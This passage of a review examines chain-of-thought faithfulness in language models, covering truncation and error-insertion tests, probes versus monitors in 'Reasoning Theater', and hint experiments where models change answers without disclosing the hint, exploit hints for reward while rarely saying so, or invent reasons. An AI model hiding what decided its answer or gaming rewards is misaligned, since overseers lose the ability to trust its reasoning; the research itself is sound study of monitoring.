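for every pair where y follows from x by the rule. If the model gives "the last bus leaves at nine" a probability of 0.97 after the passenger's premises, δ is at least 0.03. As it stands, the measure is too strict. Suppose the text also contains the premises about the rain and the umbrella, so that modus ponens can lead to either of two conclusions. These are different continuations, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and δ is at least 1/2 even for a perfect reasoner. The measure works better if one asks a question that only one of the conclusions answers.

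Floridi and colleagues are mainly concerned with abduction, the kind of inference that leads from evidence to an explanation. Their argument has these steps:

1. In training, a model gathers statistical correlations from text. It then writes by choosing tokens according to the probabilities it has learned.
2. The model has no explicit representation of meaning, truth or causes, and does not check its claims against the world.
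3. The training text contains a great many explanations by people, so the text a model finds probable often has the form of an explanation.
4. The statistics of human writing are therefore enough to explain why the output looks like reasoning.

Asked why a car might not start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil and then choose the battery as more likely. A mechanic might give the same answer after weighing the two causes. Floridi and colleagues hold that the model ends with that choice because people usually do. They attribute models' successes on reasoning tests to the many similar examples in the training text, and add that models often fail when a problem's format changes.

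Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) answer arguments of this type in *Deflating Deflationism*. "It is only predicting the next token" can replace "it is reasoning" only if the two explanations compete and the one about tokens is better. Often they do not compete. A description of neurons and a belief about the last bus can both correctly explain why the passenger leaves the restaurant. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical task, and a system trained to predict text might learn logic to do it.

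The explanation about tokens is not clearly better either, because it fits any output and so predicts none in particular. Next-token prediction is compatible both with the hypothesis that a model has learned modus ponens, which predicts success with unfamiliar sentences, and with the hypothesis that it matches superficial patterns, which predicts failure.

This reply undermines the argument from how models work to the claim that they do not reason, but it doesn't show that they do. A model could complete the sentence about Socrates from memory. Models' failures also need careful interpretation. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son refuses, saying "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models kept giving this answer even when the dead parent was the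 mother. The models had evidently matched the question to a familiar answer. But people do something similar when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built it, and we don't conclude from this that people cannot reason.

### Checking the steps

Support is the condition that each written step follows from what came before or is made likely by it. One can test for support without settling this dispute, by checking the steps themselves. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* introduces ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write, check and complete proofs in very simple formal notation. A program checks the proofs, tolerating small slips in notation and finding the first substantive error. The symbols don't stand for anything in the world, so knowledge of the world doesn't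 help. The researchers tested 24 models released from late 2024 onwards.

For three of these models, the researchers compare the share of correct answers on MATH 500, a test of mathematics problems, with success at writing proofs in simple propositional logic:

| Model | Correct answers, MATH 500 | Proof writing, ProofGrid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

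The models get nearly the same number of answers right but differ greatly in how often they can write a valid proof. The two tests use different problems, so the gap does not directly measure how many correct answers rested on bad reasoning. But it shows that we cannot infer the quality of a model's steps from the accuracy of its answers. On a harder proof-writing task, OpenAI's o3 scored 22% and its o4-mini only 6%, although o4-mini had reportedly scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

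The researchers also found that models often write proofs containing a mistaken inference that they reject when shown it in isolation. Such a model is not reliably disposed to endorse its own steps, so it lacks explicit taking in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense, at least for those steps. It may have learned the correct rule but fail to apply it in the middle of a long proof, which would be a performance error, like a person losing their place.

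Most chains of thought are in ordinary language, which a proof checker cannot process. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a method that translates each step into first-order logic and identifies the premises it relies on, which may come from a source text, earlier steps or common knowledge. An automated solver then checks whether the step follows. The result is only as reliable as the translation and the added premises. "Holidays are short, so the last bus leaves at nine" becomes valid once one adds the premise "If holidays are short, the last bus leaves at nine". Someone still has to judge whether the added premises are true and whether the model had any reason to use them.

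A text already written in a formal language does not need to be translated. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

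Lean would accept the same lines from a person, a model or a random process. The proof therefore fully meets the condition of support, whether or not Claude took any premise to support any conclusion. It also counts against the claim by Floridi and colleagues that a language model "proves nothing". By Alpöge's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got far ahead near the end. Neither could have copied the whole proof, because nobody had proved the conjecture before.

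Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes separate computer checks that confirmed both this proof and a version of only 76,000 lines that appeared on November 25. Both versions derive the theorem completely, but checking their steps cannot show whether either follows the route by which Claude and Alpöge found it.

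## Dependence: whether the answer comes from the written steps

Suppose a model writes that the buses run on the Sunday timetable, so the last one leaves at nine, and then answers "yes" to the friend's question. Newness fails if the model would have said "yes" without writing anything, and dependence fails if it would have said "yes" even after writing that the last bus leaves at ten.

Researchers can test both conditions by changing the chain and asking for the answer again. Let P(a | Γ, C) be the probability that the model answers a given the prompt Γ and the chain C.

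- **Newness** holds if P(a | Γ, ∅) is low, where ∅ is an empty chain.
- **Dependence** holds if P(a | Γ, C′) is clearly lower than P(a | Γ, C) when C′ is a copy of the chain with relevant steps removed or altered.

Dependence can hold without newness. A model that could have said "yes" at once may still say "no" if someone changes its chain to put the buses on the weekday timetable. Newness without dependence is also possible, because every extra token gives the model another forward pass. It might use those passes to work out the answer in its activations, whatever the words are.

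Probes don't change the text, so they can show that the upcoming answer is present in the activations but not that the model uses that information.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the chain

The behavioural tests go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They took an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, sampled 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice tests, and changed the chains in four ways:

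- **Early answering:** they cut the chain after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- **Adding mistakes:** they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model write the rest, and asked for the answer.
- **Filler:** they replaced the whole chain with dots.
- **Paraphrasing:** they had a model reword the beginning of the chain, and let the original model continue from there.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find what percentage of the population has at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model used the altered figure, although the question still gave 24%. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

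The effect varied widely between tests. The last two columns of the table give roughly the average share of answers that changed, over all the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

| Test | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
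| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the science questions, the model nearly always gave the answer it would have given without the chain. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a lack of improvement does not show that the answers are independent of the chain.

Giving the model dots instead of a chain of thought did not raise accuracy on any test, which is evidence against the idea that the chain helps only by providing extra forward passes. Paraphrasing the chain made little difference, so the benefit did not come from a code hidden in its exact wording.

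Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes changed their answers when they wrote a full chain of thought instead of none. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison with three other families of models and found a similar pattern under some conditions. But the paper also noted that weak models often choose the same letter whatever the options are. A model that always picks "A" gives the same answer with and without a chain, so it looks unfaithful. To correct for this, the researchers divided the share of unchanged answers by the share of questions on which the model picks the same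 letter after the options are shuffled. Most of the apparent unfaithfulness of the weaker models disappeared. The adjusted measure correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74), which made the researchers doubt that it tracks faithfulness at all.

The correlation is easier to understand if the measure tests whether the chain produces an answer the model did not already have. A capable model gets many questions right with or without a chain, so removing the chain often leaves its answer unchanged. This does not show whether the answer depends on the chain when there is one. Someone who knows a sum by heart may still work it out on paper, and would change their answer if the paper showed a different result. Detecting this kind of dependence requires altering the chain rather than removing it. Even then, the test can miss dependence if the model has another way to reach the answer that takes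 over when the first fails.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the filler test to chains that don't mention a hint in the prompt, to check whether those chains still affect the answer.

### *Reasoning Theater*

The chains in Lanham and colleagues' study averaged four sentences, but reasoning models write far more. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The questions in both sets have four options.

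At many points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, by three methods:

- **An attention probe** reads the activations for all the text so far and gives a probability for each option. Ordinary probes, which read the activations at a single token, performed near chance. The attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight.
- **A forced answer** comes from cutting the chain and making the model choose an option immediately.
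- **A monitor** is another language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text so far and reports the answer that the text has settled on, or "N/A" if there is none yet.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

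To measure the gap, they compared how fast the methods improved. They divided each chain into twenty parts, calculated how steeply the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose in each part, and averaged the difference between the two slopes. They did the same with forced answers in place of the probe. A value near 0 means additional text helped both methods equally.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
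|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 shows a sharp contrast between easy and hard questions, and GPT-OSS shows a weaker one. The measure compares rates of improvement, not levels, so a probe that stayed thirty percentage points ahead of the monitor throughout would score 0. For DeepSeek-R1 on the harder questions, though, the accuracy curves of the probe and monitor also start close together.

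Boppana and colleagues then ran MMLU-Redux on four smaller models that DeepSeek had made by training existing models on R1's output. A probe generally predicted the answer at the start more accurately in larger models, though the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. A small model can thus need written reasoning for a question that a large one can answer without it.

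If a model wrote "wait, that's wrong" just for show, one would expect it to do so even when its activations already pointed firmly to one answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains on MMLU-Redux, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. These chains contained about 20 reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracks per thousand steps, compared with 45 in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such moments reflect real uncertainty. The difference supports a tendency in that direction, but a ratio of about two to one is too small to justify their summary that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in belief.

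The timing was also unclear. They looked for jumps of 20% in the probe's leading probability within ten steps of each written reconsideration. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump, which would fit the text describing a change that had already happened. For GPT-OSS, the reconsideration tended to come before the jump. The results changed substantially with the window size and threshold, so they do not show whether the text causes the change or describes it.

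Stopping the chain early gives a better idea of how much of the text is needed for the answer. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached a set threshold, and used the probe's choice as the answer. With a 95% threshold on MMLU-Redux, this kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. So even on hard questions, much of the chain often comes after the answer has settled, though the earlier part may be essential.

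### Whether a decodable answer is a belief

Predicting a model's answer does not show that the model already believes it. A friend who knows the bus passenger well might predict a "yes" before the passenger has thought about the question. Similarly, a probe might detect features of the question that usually lead the model to option B, even though the model has not yet settled on B. By the standard adopted earlier, the model explicitly believes an answer only if it would affirm it at once and can use it in what it writes next.

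Forced answers are direct evidence about willingness. On the easier questions they matched the final answer from the start, so newness often fails there. It is harder to establish whether the model uses the early answer. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% from the first step. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. The early answer may have guided that text or had no effect on it until the end.

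Continuing to reason after reaching an answer is not always a pretence either. A person who is 90% sure of an answer often checks it. In another example, about what a line of Python 3 code prints, the probe's confidence rose to 90% for an answer that fitted Python 2. At step 38 the text mentioned the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe changed to another answer. If the model had stopped when it first seemed sure, it would have missed the correction. "Performative" therefore fairly describes text that could not have changed the answer, but confidence alone does not identify such text.

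*When Does a Language Model Commit?* avoids trained probes and uses the model's own probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, let S(yes) be the logarithm of the probability that the model would continue the text so far with a "yes" verdict, and define S(no) in the same way. Then

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

The model has committed at the earliest point where δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 and the favoured answer never changes afterwards. A margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88% when only the two answers are considered.

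The researchers asked Qwen3-4B, a small model, to write five lines ending in a verdict. When the question was whether the sum of four numbers was even, the verdict appeared after about 43 tokens, and the model had committed to it about 17 tokens earlier, well into the text. When the model had to compare two sums, it committed an average of 31 tokens before the verdict, within the first few tokens of the text. The gap in the first task is compatible with dependence, since a model that works out a sum in one line and reports the verdict in a later one would also produce a gap. The second result is better evidence against newness.

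The definition can only be applied afterwards, because nobody can tell at the time whether the favoured answer will change. It also depends on the wording of the possible verdicts, and the researchers do not claim to measure belief in general. When they altered the activations to shift δ, the model's later answers did not reliably change. So δ precisely measures what the model is inclined to say, but the experiment did not show that the model uses δ to produce its answer.

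Other attempts to track beliefs during a chain found much less. Sosis studied models with up to 14 billion parameters, none trained as a reasoning model, on simple arithmetic problems with three options. No model got more than half of the questions right without a chain, but all but the smallest got over three quarters right with one. When Sosis cut the chains short and asked for an answer, the models did barely better most of the way through than at the start. Probes could not predict the answer until the model had practically calculated it.

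Sosis presents this as a failure to find beliefs that develop during reasoning, but it is also what one would expect if newness held and the models worked out their answers by writing. The failure of the probes is weak evidence by itself, since they read one token at a time, and Boppana and colleagues found that such probes also fail where attention probes succeed. The forced answers do not have this problem. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues likewise studied when models settle their answers to multi-step arithmetic problems, and found that the computation takes place during the chain. In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) tried to track beliefs on a logical problem to separate the parts of a chain that influence the answer from those that only sound plausible.

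There is a further possibility between having an answer and having none. A model may lean towards an answer and write a chain that favours it. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated the initial leaning from the probabilities of direct answers, and examined its effect on the reasoning a model writes and on how the model uses that reasoning to answer. *Martingale Score* proposes a test for such bias. If bₜ is the model's present credence in a claim and bₜ₊₁ its credence after more reasoning, rational updating requires

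E[bₜ₊₁ | bₜ] = bₜ

A model should not be able to predict which way its credence will move, because it should already have made any change it can predict. If its credence regularly rises when it starts above one half, the model is reinforcing its initial opinion. The answer may then depend on the written steps, but the steps also depend on the opinion they are supposed to test.

Like other coherence norms, this one is too strict for a reasoner who is not logically omniscient, because a passenger who has not yet considered r will predictably become more confident of it by reasoning well. The test is better suited to comparing a model's updates across many questions where the truth is equally likely to lie on either side.

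### Errors that a model follows or ignores

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) extended the test of adding mistakes to a much larger scale. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps and altered one step, for example by changing a number or confidently asserting a wrong option. They then removed everything after that step and had the model continue. Sometimes the model carried on as if the error were not there, which they call silent bypass. Sometimes it pointed out the error and corrected it, and sometimes it followed the error to a wrong answer.

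They tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The table shows how often each model followed the error, with its ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Questions | Gemma | Llama | R1-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
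| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on questions that were harder for them. The comparison between GSM8K and the other sets is not quite fair, because Jia and Mu used numerical errors for GSM8K and verbal ones elsewhere, so they also ran the missing combinations on Gemma. It followed verbal errors in GSM8K 6.5% of the time and numerical errors in the multi-step arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard 64.5% of the time. Among the MMLU subjects, which all have the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

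The grading adds some uncertainty. Whether a response was labelled as silently ignoring an error or correcting it depended heavily on the instructions given to the labelling language model. Two human annotators agreed in every case on whether the model had followed the error. But on a random sample of BIG-Bench Hard, they found that the model followed the error only 24% of the time, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The human figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the pattern across benchmarks remains but is less steep.

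When a model follows an altered step to a wrong answer, that is good evidence of dependence. Silent bypass is harder to interpret. Jia and Mu changed only one step, so the model still had the question and all the earlier steps. If someone altered q in the passenger's notes, the passenger could infer it again from p and p → q without comment, relying on the rest of the notes and ignoring only the mistake. A high rate of bypass on GSM8K therefore shows that the answer did not depend on the altered step, but it does not show that the answer did not depend on the chain at all.

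Jia and Mu attribute the R1-trained model's low rates mainly to its habit of checking its own work. However, they altered the explanation the model writes after its chain of thought has ended, when it may already have had its answer. The low rates are therefore little evidence of how much the answer depends on the chain itself.

### Consistent chains that the model ignores

In ordinary models, nobody knows for certain which route led to an answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, removed some of this uncertainty by training very small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, on a single task. Each example has the form

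a × b − c → d − c → o

where d is the product of a and b, and o is the result. All arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that numbers start again from 0 after 96. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19, and the result is −1, or 96.

A chain is consistent if both steps follow the rules of arithmetic. Consistency corresponds to the condition of support, but it does not show whether the model subtracted 19 from 18 or calculated everything from the original expression. Replacing 18 with another number, such as 50, tests this. A model that uses the written step will now answer 50 − 19 = 31, while one that skips it will still give its original answer.

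Wang and colleagues corrupted some of the training examples by replacing numbers at random. With little or no corruption, the models learned to reason step by step, although skipping the written step would have fitted uncorrupted examples equally well. They attribute this to training favouring the simpler of two rules, since using the written step takes one subtraction and skipping it takes a multiplication and a subtraction. When they made the original expression more complicated, the models kept using the written step at higher levels of corruption.

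Above a threshold, the models began to ignore the step. In one experiment, 1% of the prompts and 10% of the written steps contained a random number. The model first learned to reason step by step. Later, when the prompt and the step disagreed, it gave almost equal probability to every answer, as if it had detected the conflict but could not resolve it. In the end it ignored the step and calculated from the prompt, which was sensible because the prompt was more reliable.

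Human writing also contains answers that are right despite a mistake in the working, so training on it could have a similar effect. The experiment does not establish this, because its networks had three layers and learned only from examples, whereas developers also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. It does prove that a network can write a correct step without using it.

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) compare support and dependence throughout a chain. They identify the earlier steps that justify each new step, and then estimate how much the model's predictions rely on those steps and how much on others. If D₂ is the information that steps obtain from their justifications and D₁ the additional information they obtain from the rest of the chain, the unfaithful share is

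D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Suppose the model writes "it is raining", then q, then r, and only q supports r. If the remark about rain makes the model more likely to write r even once q is there, that influence counts towards D₁. In the experiments, a larger unfaithful share at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty, but was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct. The share does not measure how much the chain matters overall. A model that calculated everything from the prompt could have a small D₁ and a small D₂, and we could learn nothing about the skipped steps from the ratio between them.

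### Why some problems need written steps

Complexity theory explains why newness should hold for at least some problems. Suppose someone rearranges five cups many times and asks where each one ended up. The obvious method is to track the arrangement after every move. But a transformer can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations in one forward pass, however long the list of moves. If it writes down the arrangement after each move, it can use one pass per move.

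*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) proves that a transformer can solve the cup problem with a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input. Without written steps, a transformer that rounds every number to a fixed number of bits provably cannot solve the problem for inputs of every length. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, the same conclusion depends on a widely held conjecture about circuits of fixed depth.

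Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), showed that the number of steps matters. With logarithmically many steps, a transformer gains only a little power. With a number proportional to the input length n, it can recognise every regular language, a class of patterns that includes the cup problem. Let CoT(r(n)) be the problems that transformers can solve in about r(n) steps, and TIME(t(n)) those that an ordinary computer, modelled as a Turing machine, can solve in about t(n) operations. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their bounds for r(n) of at least n are

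TIME(r(n)) ⊆ CoT(r(n)) ⊆ TIME(r(n)²)

It follows that transformers with polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time.

The newest result makes this more precise. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that for suitable r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

A transformer can solve some problems in about n^1.01 steps that it cannot solve in a number of steps proportional to n. The proof starts from the bounds above and the theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Le and colleagues refine this coarse separation by adding blank symbols to the input, so that the same number of steps is smaller relative to the input's length. Their method does not work for fewer than n steps, so it does not settle how a transformer with a chain compares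 with one without.

These theorems describe idealised networks in which the number of layers stays fixed while inputs grow without limit, and the text fully determines the next token. Merrill and Sabharwal, like Le and colleagues, also assume logarithmic precision, a special form of normalisation, and attention that averages over the positions with the highest scores. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that models in practice use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight, and that seemingly small choices about attention and precision can change what a transformer can compute. The theorems also do not show that training will find a network that uses its steps well. They cannot determine whether a particular exam question needs a chain, though they fit the finding that written steps matter more on problems that are hard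 for the model.

A model can need its written steps even if a reader can't understand them. For example, five cups have 120 possible arrangements. A model could write each arrangement out in full, or it could learn to use a different unrelated word for each, such as "apple" for one and "river" for another. Both chains would hold the same information for later passes, and the answer would depend on both equally, but a reader could follow only the first. The theorems apply to both chains because they treat tokens as places to store intermediate results.

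The intermediate results need not be text either. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly and so gain sequential steps without writing anything. According to results it reviews, such a network can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations.

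Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a model's words have their ordinary meaning for the model. In Lanham and colleagues' paraphrasing test, the model that reworded the chains could not see the question and would have had no reason to preserve a private code. Accuracy stayed almost the same, which suggests that the assistant they tested in 2023 was using the sentences' ordinary meaning. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer puts no direct pressure on a model to keep its words readable, so researchers need to repeat the test on newer reasoning models.

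## Disclosure: whether the chain states what decided the answer

Even when an answer depends on the written steps, the chain may fail the disclosure condition by leaving out something that helped decide the answer.

Suppose a prompt tells a model that the buses are running on the Sunday timetable, but not when the last Sunday bus leaves. It adds that a colleague of the passenger thinks the last bus leaves at nine. The model writes "The buses run on the Sunday timetable, and the last Sunday bus leaves at nine", and answers "yes". Without the colleague's remark, it would have written "at ten" and answered "no". The answer depends on the written steps, since changing "nine" to "ten" in the chain would change it. But disclosure fails, because the chain presents the time as something the model already knew and doesn't mention the colleague. The reverse happens if the model mentions the remark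 in its chain but would give the same answer whatever it wrote.

A reader cannot check disclosure from the chain alone, because the text doesn't show when a consideration has been left out. Researchers therefore plant a consideration in the prompt so they know what to look for.

### The hint experiment

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which biased prompts toward one answer, for example by adding a suggestion from a supposed expert or by using worked examples in which the position of the right option followed a pattern. These cues changed the models' answers, but the chains rarely mentioned them. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as a test of a simple causal picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the chain. If that were right, prompts that led to similar chains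 should also lead to the same answer.

Later studies mostly follow these steps:

1. Ask a question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, usually a wrong one.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain acknowledges the hint.

The result is

disclosure rate = (influenced cases where the chain acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced cases)

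The third step is there because a model that ignores a hint has nothing to disclose.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models, using six types of hint and multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the omissions were not simply due to a lack of space. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the acknowledgment rates modestly before they levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

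Models sometimes change their answers without a hint, so a change after a hint does not prove that the hint caused it. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave two small models hints towards the right answer on problems they had just got wrong, and kept the cases where a model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. When asked those problems once more without a hint, the models solved 59% of them. Hints towards a randomly chosen wrong option are a safer test, because a model is less likely to arrive at that option by chance.

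### Twelve open-weight reasoning models

In *Lie to Me*, Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The study used 498 questions and six hints towards wrong answers, for 41,832 runs. One hint moved the target option to position A, which added no text for a chain to mention. The other five changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the chain treated the hint as a basis for the answer in 7,161 of these cases, or 69.7%.

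| Hint | What the prompt claims | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt list this option as the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

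The models' rates ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size explained very little of this variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and OLMo-3.1, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

Models were thus least open about social pressure and most open about breaking rules. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving 445 logical puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Perhaps a hint that conflicts with the model's working gives it a disagreement to discuss, while a hint that agrees only makes the same conclusion more likely. If so, experiments with misleading hints overestimate how often models disclose influences in ordinary use, where most of the information in a prompt is helpful.

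### Influences that appear in the chain but not in the answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases, all from the same experiment, in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer. It searched the chain of thought and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

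| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Chain omits the hint | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The models differed widely in how often they used hint-related words in the chain but not in the answer. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93.0% of its chains but in none of its 819 answers, whereas Qwen3.5-27B used them in the chain alone in only 19.6% of cases. Models were most open about the professor hint, which they mentioned in both the chain and the answer in 58.8% of cases.

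Disclosure concerns the chain, so a model can satisfy it by mentioning a hint there, even if the answer leaves the hint out. That omission matters to users who see only the answer. *Lie to Me* describes a similar gap between chain and answer as models "systematically" suppressing the acknowledgment, but this goes beyond the evidence. The answer to a multiple-choice question may be a brief summary that omits most of the reasoning. Evidence of suppression would have to show that answers omit hints more often than other considerations that mattered just as much.

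Counting keywords is also crude. The list for the consistency hint includes "consistent", and a chain of several thousand tokens may well contain "this is consistent with option B" for reasons unrelated to the hint. Keywords appeared in one text or the other in about 83% of the consistency cases, but the Sonnet judge found an acknowledgment in only 35.5% of nearly the same cases.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

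In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for undisclosed influences in ordinary questions rather than in questions with artificial, planted hints. They generated 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer is "yes". They asked each of 15 leading models of the time every question ten times.

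One pair concerned the Ajay River, in India, and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered "no" again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered "no" 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each chain looks reasonable by itself, and the inconsistency shows only when the two are compared.

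Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three criteria:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

GPT-4o-mini met the criteria on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, on 0.04% (two pairs). Claude's rate was slightly higher with a budget of 64,000 tokens. On some questions that it had declined to answer for lack of information under the smaller budget, it wrote a longer chain under the larger one and invented reasons for a "yes" or a "no".

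These percentages are not comparable with those from hint experiments. Chen and colleagues' 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a share of the cases where a hint had changed the answer, whereas the 0.04% is a share of all pairs, including the many where no leaning had any effect. The test also misses every case where the leaning favours the right answer.

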